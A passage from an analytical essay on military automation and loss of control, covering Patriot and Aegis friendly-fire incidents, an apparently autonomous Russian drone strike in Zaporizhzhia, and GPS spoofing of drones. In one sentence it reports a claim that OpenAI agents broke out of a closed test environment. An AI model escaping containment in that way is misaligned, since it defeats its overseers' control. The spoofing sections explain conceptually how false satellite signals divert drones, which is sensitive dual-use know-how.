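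Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode and needed only a ready launcher to fire, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile. Hawley thinks the interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the expected position and found an F/A-18 instead, although Scharre calls the reason unclear. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004), and died instantly.

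The standby setting was meant as an interlock, but making a launcher ready both prepared it to fire and, in automatic mode, gave the final permission to fire. An officer who wanted only to prepare a launcher therefore also authorized it to fire. A separate firing control would have left time to discover that the track was false. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because, it said, there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

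The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This ended the shootdowns, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. But Hawley points out that the order also removed Patriot from combat, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands.

Scharre sees the episode as evidence that people can stop a failure from spreading. He thinks the conditions behind the Tornado's loss would have recurred if nobody had been able to halt Patriot. In training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. A near miss came the next day, when a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired first and destroyed the radar, without killing anyone.

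He is probably right that human control limited the losses to two aircraft. But commanders' first attempt to prevent another shootdown failed within two weeks, and their second worked by making Patriot nearly useless against the missiles it was there to stop. An army under heavier attack might not have been able to accept losing that defense.

### Crews trained to trust the machine

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the habit of accepting a machine's output without properly checking it. Hawley had warned the Army about it in an unpublished 1992 paper, in which he summarised the research on people and automation, applied it to air defence, and advised caution about using Patriot in automatic mode. The Army was pleased with Patriot's performance in the Gulf War and ignored the warning. It then gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

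In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and that they watch it less closely the longer it works. When it fails, they have to work out what is happening from scratch before they can do anything useful. Automation also takes away the practice they would need to do this well. He concludes that a Patriot system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

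Much of the problem was the training. Crews practised set procedures and passed if they carried them out correctly, which taught them little about recognising a false alarm. Hawley compares such crews to the software because both handle familiar situations well but can fail badly in unfamiliar ones. He wants crews to train on hard cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it more closely.

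Hawley's evidence is mostly long observation, without controlled experiments, and he took part in the argument he describes. But he made the prediction 11 years before the shootdowns, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is more cautious and thinks researchers in his field can predict the kinds of errors people will make, but not when they will happen or how many there will be.

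More suspicion of the computer would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because the crew would still have had one minute, no IFF reply and no wider picture of the sky. They could have waited, but they had little to check the computer against. Hawley also recognises the opposite danger, that operators who insist on supervising every shot will be overwhelmed when many missiles attack at once. He accepts that such attacks call for a high degree of automation.

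After 2003, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, the Army had not lengthened training by much, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software when events did not follow the script.

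### Aegis and the captain's key

In *Army of None*, Scharre presents the US Navy's Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends its cruisers and destroyers, as a better approach than Patriot's. His account draws largely on a Captain Galluch, who had commanded the Aegis warship USS Ramage. Patriot's designers wrote its rules years in advance, and its operators could only choose among a handful of modes. An Aegis crew writes many of its own rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, for the threats it expects on a deployment.

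These rules can give different targets different degrees of automation. In manual mode, people direct the engagement. Semi-Auto and Auto SM modes automate more of the work but still need a person to fire. Only Auto-Special fires without further permission. A captain could use it against cruise missiles, which give little warning, but still require a person to fire on aircraft. Only the captain, or an officer the captain has authorized in writing, can activate doctrine.

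When a ship reaches its operating area, the crew tests the doctrine against the real traffic there to see whether anything would trigger a mistaken launch. They can do this safely because no electricity can reach the launchers until somebody inserts and turns a key in the Fire Inhibit Switch. The switch is a hardware interlock, so a software error can't override it.

Scharre watched Galluch's team fight simulated engagements ashore. Even with Auto-Special on, no missiles launched until an officer turned the key, and the officer turned it back as soon as they had launched. In manual mode the whole process took less than a minute. In one run the team let the computer fire a missile and then destroyed it in flight.

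With Auto-Special on, though, turning the key has much the same effect as making Patriot's launchers ready in automatic mode. In both cases, the operator meets the last condition for firing, and the computer then fires. The sailors were safer mainly because they knew exactly what the key would do. Scharre was also watching a skilled team that knew what was coming. The demonstration shows how the Navy wants Aegis crews to behave, but it is much weaker evidence of how they behave under attack.

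### Iran Air 655

An Aegis ship made the worst air-defence mistake in this comparison. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when two aircraft took off in close succession from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both civilian and military flights. An Iranian F-14 fighter turned away, while Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner, followed its normal route towards the ship. The crew confused the two tracks. After several warnings went unanswered, the captain gave the order to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

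Scharre treats this as the reverse of the Patriot shootdowns, because people made the fatal mistake during a confusing gunfight. He argues that more automation might have prevented it. The airliner was flying a commercial route and its IFF was working, so an automated system following well-written doctrine should not have fired on it.

That is plausible, but it depends on how good the doctrine is. The Tornado's crew was following published procedures too, and the aircraft still matched Patriot's criteria for a missile. A rule that spares any aircraft with a working IFF would have saved Iran Air 655 but not the Tornado. The airliner's case also makes it hard to argue that human control is a safeguard in itself, because a human made the decision with a working IFF signal available as evidence. Far more people died than in the two Patriot shootdowns.

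Scharre replies that the Navy learned from the Vincennes disaster. Hawley told him that the Navy had spent a lot of money learning to use Aegis without repeating such mistakes, and that its leaders were "absolutely paranoid" about another Vincennes. Aegis crews also use their system constantly at sea, while Patriot crews spend much of a deployment watching their screens. Scharre wrote that there had been no similar incident in nearly 30 years.

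### Friendly fire since 2024

The run ended on December 22, 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had mistaken the aircraft, which was equipped to refuel other jets, for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The two people aboard the jet ejected seconds before the impact and had only minor injuries. The American Homefront Project (2025) reported that the ship carried the latest version of Aegis.

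The Navy published its findings a year later. According to Janes, it blamed a lack of training with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), officials said the shootdown was preventable despite the pressure of combat.

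These are mostly the faults that Hawley found in the Army, but here they appeared in the Navy, which he and Scharre had held up as the better example. The shootdown makes Aegis's long clean record weaker evidence of its safety, though one incident doesn't make Aegis as error-prone as Patriot was in 2003, when two of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. Scharre counted years at sea, and most of those years probably involved few decisions under missile attack, which are the ones that test a crew. The Navy's methods may well work, but only while it keeps funding the training they depend on.

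Friendly fire has continued in the war with Iran. On December 4, 2026, another American aircraft shot down a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot ejected. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts four American fighters lost in apparent friendly fire. The military attributed the F-16's loss to "incorrect targeting" (Phillips, 2026, *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft*). That phrase could cover a mistake by a pilot, a sensor or a computer.

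## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026: a drone with no link to an operator

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It apparently had no antenna to receive an order, so nobody could have recalled it, whereas a Patriot crew can abort a missile after launch. The Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage believe its operators sent it to a filling station and left an onboard computer to pick the exact target. If they are right, it was an autonomous weapon with the human fully out of the loop.

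### The attack

The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a cheap Russian attack aircraft that looks like a large model aeroplane. Its body is made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam, according to 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. The Molniya carries up to 5 kg of explosive and flies 30 to 60 km, depending on the version.

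The drone was heading for the filling station when it crashed into a wall and exploded, according to the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). The shrapnel killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two other people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) identifies the other two as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, and adds that the drone had failed to get round a building near the station.

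The regional governor gave a slightly different account that day. He said the drone had struck the grounds of the station and damaged cars, killing two people and injuring nine, including an eight-year-old boy (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). The third victim presumably died later. Both accounts could be true if the wall stood at the edge of the station, but it is unclear how far the drone was from the tanks.

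Ukraine had some warning. On July 1 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised the defence minister, reported that a Molniya carrying only a camera and a computer had attacked an important site. InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) quotes him as calling this a bad sign, because he had seen the same arrangement in another Russian drone, the V2U. Two days later he said that Russia was using such Molniyas in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer helped. Many of these detectors work by picking up radio signals, so they cannot detect a drone without a radio.

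### What the wreckage shows

The physical evidence is fairly good. Investigators found Molniyas that had cameras but no antennas. The drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robotics and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials showed the remains of two such drones to Times reporters, who photographed the computers. Nvidia confirmed what they were and said it does not sell them in Russia, though resellers offer them widely.

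The drone that killed three people may not have been either of those. The Times article doesn't show the fatal drone's wreckage, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the investigation. Ukrainian investigators say they examined the wreckage and that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

These facts make an ordinary radio-controlled drone very unlikely, but they don't show that the computer chose the target. A drone could use a camera and a computer only to navigate, by comparing the ground with stored pictures, and then dive at a point somebody had picked before launch. The experts did find terrain images on the computer, which Russia had not encrypted. Their case for autonomous targeting rests on code they say they also found there, showing which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, such as propane tanks. So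 far only the Ukrainian side seems to have described that code.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Times that the Nvidia computer "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. The code would be better proof, because the general-purpose computer could do many other jobs on a drone.

Even if the experts are right about the code, the recognition software may not have identified a tank before the crash. Kramer describes the drone as still trying to navigate towards the station when it hit the wall, so the targeting system may have played no part in the deaths. Bondar's claim is consistent with this, since she called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone equipped with such a system killed civilians. There may have been earlier cases. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks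 Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the V2U had attacked groups of people, including at markets, but an AI system wrote the summary, and it mentions harm without specifying deaths.

The Russian government does not appear to have commented on the strike. Russian news sites have written about the drones, but largely by repeating Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian adviser. Five days before the strike, Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) presented his alarm as good news, a sign that Russian drones were becoming harder to jam. In September, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) quoted him as saying that Molniyas carry the parameters of particular buildings and equipment, and navigate by camera instead of satellite. Neither article independently confirms his claims.

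### From camera to impact

Machine vision was already common in drones on both sides. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Ukrainian forces demonstrated it in March 2024, and that Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system, in May 2025. The new Molniyas are meant to work without a pilot, whereas in most drones with machine vision a pilot selects the target over a radio link or fibre-optic cable and the computer handles only the last stretch of flight.

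The details of their software are not public, but the reported findings fit a common design. Before launch, operators load a route, pictures of the terrain along it and a type of target. In flight, the computer compares camera images with the stored pictures to locate the drone. Near the destination, a recognition model searches each camera frame for objects of the chosen type. Developers train such a model on thousands of labelled images until it finds patterns that distinguish a propane tank from, for example, a parked car. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that this drone was "trained in virtual reality", which suggests that many of its training images were simulated.

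The model usually draws a box around each possible target and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold the developers set, the guidance software steers the drone to keep the box in the middle of the picture until the drone hits something.

### Where the errors come in

A recognition model can mistake another object for a propane tank or miss a real one. Developers can reduce one kind of error by adjusting the threshold, but this usually increases the other. Simulated training is cheap, but it may prepare a model poorly for a real tank in smoke, in shadow or half hidden behind a van. The drone also needs a programmed response for when it finds no tank. It cannot get instructions from an operator, and unless its designers planned for a landing, it will come down somewhere with its explosives. It is unclear what a Molniya does in that case, although this is one of the most important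 parts of the design for the people below.

Software that correctly recognises a filling station must still select an aim point. The station may have several tanks and pumps, some of them next to a queue of cars. A pilot who cared about the people in the queue could pick another tank or turn away. Software would do this only if it could recognise people and had a rule for what to do when it did, and nothing in the reported findings suggests that the Molniya had such a rule. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

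The drone in Zaporizhzhia evidently failed at the simpler task of flying. A program that keeps a tank in the middle of the picture steers more or less straight at it. That works over an open field, but in a city there may be a building in the way, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover while its computer finds a way round. The cause could also have been a small error in its position, a late turn or a gust of wind. As far as anyone knows, the drone did not misidentify anything, so the accident is more like the torpedo failure that sank Tang than the Patriot crew's mistake about the Tornado.

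A human pilot with a video link might have seen the wall or the people running, but might still have hit the wall. The crew that launched this drone could see neither the wall nor the people. Armies give up the link because an enemy can jam or hijack it, and because pilots have become prime targets.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often the Molniya's recognition software picks the wrong target in the field. An error rate of 10% comes up in the debate, but *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) cites it for Lavender, an Israeli program that the military approved after checking a random sample of its results. Lavender uses surveillance data to rank people by how likely they are to be militants. It does not interpret pictures from a moving aircraft, so its error rate does not show how often a drone would err.

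Measuring how often the drone makes mistakes would require many flights, with a record of what it attacked and what it should have attacked. A drone without a link sends back no video, so its developers need another way to see what happened, such as a second drone watching from a distance. The Ukrainians who collect the wreckage may know more about the drone's mistakes than the Russians do. If the recovered software still runs, the Ukrainians could test it on pictures of real filling stations and count the errors, though this test would miss crashes like the one on July 6.

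### Loss of control, or a weapon doing its job?

The crew could not have stopped this drone once it took off. To count as a loss of control, though, the drone must also have acted against their intentions, which is much more doubtful.

The drone hit a wall, but on the Ukrainian account the Russian forces that launched it intended an explosion at a city filling station in the afternoon. RFE/RL's *Russia Targets Ukrainian Gas Stations With Drone Strikes* (2026) reports that Russian forces had destroyed more than 150 filling stations in three months, using a different drone, the Geran-2. In Aaj News' *Russia attacks retail fuel stations in Ukraine, killing one, official says* (2026), published five days before the strike, Ukrainian authorities describe nearly daily attacks on fuel stations in four frontline regions, including Zaporizhzhia. Local air-defence officials told the Times that Russia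 was testing its autonomous drones on pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

If the drone had worked as intended and blown up a propane tank, it might have killed more people. Whoever sent it must have expected deaths or not cared about them. The drone therefore missed its target in a deliberate attack, and its owners had chosen to make it unstoppable. In LaBossiere's terms, the strike belongs with the doomsday of obedient weapons.

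By every account, the Zaporizhzhia drone went where its operators sent it, and nobody has identified a constraint that it broke. The evidence from the strike therefore doesn't support Gordon's claim that armed agents in Ukraine are already escaping the few constraints that armies place on them. She makes that claim after describing how OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment.

The strike is still a bad sign for the risk of faulty code. A crew that launches a drone it cannot recall depends entirely on the software, and cannot intervene if it picks the wrong kind of target. The damage from one such error is limited for now, since a Molniya carries one small warhead and can use it only once, but a group of six running the same program could make the same error six times.

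Kramer reports that some experts draw the opposite lesson and argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI. They reason that a shell or an unguided bomb falls on whatever is there, while a weapon with a camera can make a decision before it strikes. This argument is reasonable when the army using the weapon is trying to spare civilians, but much weaker when the army has chosen a filling station as the target.

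### Limits drawn on a map

One way to restrain a weapon that nobody can recall is to limit where it may attack. A Ukrainian test that became public in June 2026 relied almost entirely on this kind of limit. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone maker Aero Center, said that about two years earlier his side had sent ten small four-rotor drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. According to Yahoo's *Ukraine's AI drones entered 'Terminator mode' and killed Russian soldiers*, their program had them fly three to five kilometres over about ten minutes before attacking.

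The drones had no live video link. Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test* says later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. All of these claims come from the manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the story as unconfirmed two months later.

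Kokhanovskyy's summary was "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", but the reported result, two soldiers and a truck, would account for perhaps three of the ten drones. Without video, nobody could tell at the time whether the others had hit the same targets, missed, or found nothing.

In Zaporizhzhia the operators reportedly gave the drone an area and a type of target. In the Bakhmut test, operators gave the drones only an area and told them to attack whatever they found there, so only the choice of area could keep them from attacking people who weren't soldiers. That might be acceptable on a stretch of front line that civilians have fled, but it would not be in Crimea, where Ukraine has also been testing AI that selects its own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from those attacks.

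In a third arrangement, the drone selects its own target but relies on a map drawn by a person. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that a Swedish drone had bombed a target this way, presumably in a trial, since Sweden is not at war. This division of labour is sensible if the map confines the drone, because people are good at knowing where a village or a friendly unit is, and they can check a line on a map before launch much more easily than they can check a neural network.

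Like the end-stops that Richard Young wanted on the guns at Lohatlha, a geographical limit doesn't depend on identifying targets correctly. If the limit works, a drone won't attack a school bus five kilometres outside the boundary, even if its recognition model classifies the bus as a troop carrier with high confidence.

But the limit doesn't protect anyone inside the boundary, who may include civilians who stayed behind, medics, soldiers trying to surrender and the drone owner's own troops. According to Yahoo, the Bakhmut test took place during a Ukrainian advance, when friendly soldiers could easily have been on the move. A person could have walked about 800 metres during the drones' ten-minute flight, and the limit can't stop people from entering the area. It would not have helped in Zaporizhzhia either, because the people who died were close to where the operators had sent the drone.

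The limit is also only as reliable as whatever enforces it. If one computer both steers the drone and checks the boundary, a single fault can disable both functions, as with the contacts inside the Mark 37 torpedo's gyro. A small battery is a cruder but more independent limit, since no software error can make a drone fly farther than its charge allows. But designers keep extending that range. Lenta.ru reports that one Molniya flew 120 kilometres in July, twice the range usually given for the type, while going around areas of electronic jamming.

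An error in navigation shifts any boundary set in software. If the computer calculates that the drone is 500 metres west of its true position, the drone can attack 500 metres beyond the eastern edge of its area without breaking any rule in its program. An enemy can cause such an error by sending false satellite signals. The Molniya reportedly avoids that problem by navigating by camera, but in a city under bombardment, some of the landmarks in its stored pictures may have been destroyed.

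## Drones captured by false signals

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American stealth drone, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his country had captured it by sending it false satellite signals. American officials said it had malfunctioned. If the engineer was right, this was a takeover, LaBossiere's second route out of control, and it didn't require breaking into the drone's software.

The drone was an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed spy aircraft. Silicon UK's *Iranians Claim Hack Brought Down US Drone Spy Plane* reports that the engineer spoke anonymously to The Christian Science Monitor and said he was working on the captured drone. He said the Iranians first jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then sent counterfeit GPS signals that made the drone appear to be at its home base in Afghanistan, and it landed in Iran. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy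 drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) places the capture over Kashmar, a city about 225 km from the Afghan border.

A senior American official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". Many specialists were also doubtful, though less dismissive. Those interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* thought Iran would have had to overcome at least three major technical hurdles. One was detecting the drone, which John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research group, said would be "almost like science fiction" for Iran, according to Iran Times. Jamming its signals would then have been comparatively easy. But American military receivers can also use an encrypted GPS signal, which is much harder to counterfeit than the civilian one.

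A WIRED article excerpted in the Radionavigation Lab's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) concluded that spoofing the drone was not implausible but much harder than Iran suggested. *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer* (Owano, 2011) reported that other GPS specialists called it technically possible but would not bet on it. These assessments still seem about right, because Iran's possession of the drone proves only that it came down in Iran. The spoofing claim depends on one anonymous engineer whose government had good reason to boast, while the US government, which denied it, had a motive to hide a weakness.

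### How a false position steers a drone

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of several satellites' signals. These signals are faint when they reach the ground. The civilian ones follow a public format and carry no proof of who sent them, so an ordinary receiver may accept a good imitation.

A drone's autopilot compares the position its receiver reports with the planned route and steers to remove any difference. Suppose a drone is exactly on course, but false signals make its receiver report a position 300 metres too far north. The autopilot turns south to correct the apparent error. Although every part has worked properly, the drone ends up 300 metres south of its course while its instruments show it on course.

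An attacker can use false position signals to steer a drone, but only crudely, because the drone is still following its owner's plan with bad information. If it carries a missile that fires only on an operator's order, the attacker cannot launch the missile by faking the drone's position.

### The test at White Sands

Six months after Iran's announcement, a team at the University of Texas at Austin tried spoofing on a civilian drone. Todd Humphreys, an engineer whom WIRED had interviewed about the RQ-170, led the team. The US Department of Homeland Security agreed to a test if the team supplied all the people and equipment, including the target drone, according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs*. The team chose a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone used by police, and rehearsed on campus.

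On the evening of June 19, 2012, at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, the Hornet Mini hovered at about 60 feet, using GPS to hold its position. The team transmitted false signals from a hilltop one kilometre away. The transmitter cost about $1,000, but its software had taken four years to develop, according to the WIRED report excerpted in the Radionavigation Lab's *Drone Hijacking?* (2012). The signals made the onboard computer calculate that the drone was rising straight up. An autopilot corrects for such a rise by descending, even if the drone has not risen.

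In *Taking It to the House*, his testimony to Congress the following month, Humphreys (2012) called this a "dramatic remote hijacking". "Hijacking" suggests more control than the team had. The team sent only false navigation signals, which could change the drone's calculated position and so make it move. These signals gave the team no access to the drone's camera or command link, and the drone had no weapons.

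The team had also made the drone easier to fool. sUAS News' *Adaptive Flight works with University of Texas for GPS spoofing tests* (2012) explains that the manufacturer sold software for flying without GPS, but the team left that mode off because it wanted to test a drone that relied on GPS. The manufacturer had a commercial interest in making this point, but it is fair. The White Sands test showed that an attacker who knew exactly where a drone of this kind was could mislead it from a kilometre away, but it was weak evidence that Iran could find a stealth aircraft and do the same.

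More worryingly, the false signals worked even though the Hornet Mini also had an altimeter, a magnetometer and an inertial unit, which senses the drone's own movements. Its software combined the readings from GPS and these sensors into one estimate of its position. The altimeter should have shown that the drone was not rising, but the software evidently gave the false GPS reading more weight.

### Diverted attack drones in Ukraine

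Ukraine has used the same principle against armed drones on a much larger scale. Its main target is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that Russia builds in large numbers and sends against cities hundreds of kilometres away. According to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, Ukraine's Pokrova system transmits false satellite navigation signals so that a Shahed keeps flying but drifts off its route.

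Ukraine's Air Force counts Russian drones as "lost" when electronic warfare keeps them from their targets. It counted 23 of 105 drones (22%) as lost on October 2, 2024, and 50 of 110 (45%) on the night of December 1. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* takes these numbers from an analysis by the Institute for the Study of War. They cover only two nights, and the category does not separate false signals from ordinary jamming. It also includes decoys, some of which would have done no damage.

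Russia then fitted its drones with antennas that better reject signals from the ground. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, found that the share of launched drones that hit something rose from 3.4% in January 2025 to 17.3% in December. He attributes the rise partly to the antennas, but also to Russia attacking more places near the border and equipping some drones with cameras and modems, which let operators steer them around defences.

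The largest claims concern a newer Ukrainian system called Lima. Its manufacturer, Cascade Systems, says it diverted 10,000 drones and 30 cruise missiles in the first three months of 2026. Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026) points out that international media have not independently verified this. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, by Anokhin's count. At that rate it would have launched about 15,400 in three months, and Lima would have diverted 65% of them. That is possible, particularly if the company counts decoys and smaller drones, but it is a high share for one system.

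When the Lima system is on, phones in Kyiv often show their location as Lima, Peru, more than 12,000 km away. Anyone in Kyiv can check this. It is good evidence that the false signals exist and reach the whole city, but it doesn't show how many drones went off course.

They also show how a takeover could affect many weapons at once. Every receiver in range that accepts the signal makes the same mistake, so the attacker doesn't have to target each drone separately. A Ukrainian officer put Lima's reach at up to 200 km, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026). Drones outside the range are unaffected, whereas a flaw in the drones' own software would not be limited by range.

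### From jamming to command

"Hijacking" can describe very different degrees of takeover:

| Degree | What the attacker achieves | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The drone loses its command link or its satellite position | Routine in Ukraine |
| Diversion | The drone goes somewhere its owner did not choose | Common in Ukraine, though the totals are uncertain |
| Capture | The attacker obtains the drone and can study or reuse it | Several cases, mostly for study |
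| Command | The attacker chooses a target and makes the weapon attack it | No confirmed case |

Even jamming can give an attacker some influence over where a drone goes. Some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) cites an officer with the call sign "Secret", who said his unit could keep such a drone circling until it ran out of fuel.

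Axe (2025), in *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones*, inferred from videos that false signals made some Shaheds calculate that they were higher than they were during an attack on Odesa in December 2025, so they came down softly on land or water. Humphreys's team had produced much the same error at White Sands. "Taking control" overstates what happened, since the Ukrainians could bring the drones down but apparently couldn't direct them to a chosen place. In another case, reported in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian soldiers neutralize Russian Molniya-2 drone using electronic warfare systems*, soldiers brought down a Molniya electronically, disarmed it and kept it for study.

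Secret's unit has come closest to taking command of an enemy drone. For a time, it could pose as a drone's operator and send an order to reconnect. The drone accepted the order, disconnected from its real operator, failed to find a new one and fell to the ground. The false order could only make the drone crash.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of someone taking command of an armed drone or robot and firing it at its owner. The closest reported cases involve Shahed drones. A source close to Ukrainian military intelligence told Le Monde in November 2024 that spoofing had sent some back into Russia and Belarus, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine sends Shahed drones back to Russia and Belarus using spoofing technology*. 19FortyFive, an American defence website, claimed that 95 drones had turned round and struck Russian positions, but it gave no evidence of any strikes and conceded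 that the Ukrainians would not have had precise control. The figure may be a count of "lost" drones, which would not show where they came down.

Undark's *Forget Killer Robots* warns that hackers could take full control of autonomous weapons and turn them against their owners, but gives no example. The lack of an example is mildly reassuring, because both sides in Ukraine have had years of practice and strong reasons to try. It is not conclusive, because an army that could command enemy drones would probably keep that secret.

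Hackers could also turn an autonomous weapon on new targets without taking command of it. A diverted Shahed usually misses the fixed point it was sent to hit. But the Bakhmut drones had orders to attack whatever they found in their area, so false signals that shifted the area could have made them attack Ukrainian soldiers.

### Defences against false signals

One defence is to authenticate the signal. A satellite can add a code that only its operator can produce, and the receiver can reject anything without it. This makes spoofing much harder, but a strong false signal can still drown out the real one. The drone then detects that it has no reliable position, which is better than having a false one. It still needs another way to navigate.

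An inertial unit is the usual backup. It tracks the drone's movements without any outside signal, so an enemy can't spoof it by radio. A drone with even a crude inertial check should reject a position reading that puts it in Peru a second after it was over Kyiv. But the unit's small measurement errors accumulate over a long flight, which makes it harder to tell a small false shift in the reported position from the unit's own drift.

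A camera can correct that drift. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Russia's Geran drones, its versions of the Shahed, now have the same kind of camera navigation as the Molniya, with stored images from Google's maps. Fog can stop the camera from working, but each method fails for different reasons, so a false satellite signal and a misleading view of the ground are unlikely to indicate the same wrong position by chance.

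That independence is useful only if the software acts on a disagreement. The Hornet Mini had the sensors for a cross-check, but its software averaged their readings, which hid the disagreement. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers civilian drones, recommends research on aircraft that change their mission or degree of autonomy when they detect signs of spoofing. It also suggests that drones in a group compare positions. The obvious rule for an armed drone is to hold fire whenever its position estimates disagree. But an enemy could then protect a target by causing a disagreement, and an army at war might leave the rule out.

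Encrypted command links address a different problem, false orders. If the drone accepts only messages that carry a secret code, an impostor like Secret's unit should fail. Encryption does not stop jamming, though, and it may be useless if an attacker gets into the software at either end of the link.

The designers therefore have to decide what a drone does when it loses contact. Returning home is a sensible safe state for a spy plane. But if the Iranian engineer's account is true, Iran captured the RQ-170 by jamming it to trigger that safe state, then sending false signals that changed where "home" was. Secret's circling drones had a similar weakness. A safe state gives little protection if the enemy can trigger it and control the information it depends on.

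Thomas Withington, an electronic-warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". Cascade has already upgraded Lima to counter Russia's better antennas, according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

### What cutting the link costs

The simplest way to prevent an enemy from hijacking a drone's command link is to build the drone without one. A drone without a radio can't obey an impostor or lose contact with its operator, but its owner also can't call it back. Russia took this approach with the Molniya drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported after the first confirmed interception that Ukraine could not jam them and had to shoot them down.

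Scharre told Undark that it was "kind of crazy" to give a lethal system much autonomy without being able to secure it. That is sound advice, but securing a drone by removing its radio link requires giving it more autonomy. Operators can then no longer recall the drone, and if it still navigates by satellite, it remains open to spoofing.

Beskrestnov, the radio specialist who had warned about the Molniyas, said in December 2026 that Kyiv now had one electronic "dome" against Shaheds that navigate by GPS and another against those under radio control. Russia was therefore using the drones' autonomous guidance and hitting the city practically "at random", according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. An attack on December 2 killed at least nine people, injured 49 and damaged the German embassy. It is unclear how many of the drones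 were guiding themselves.

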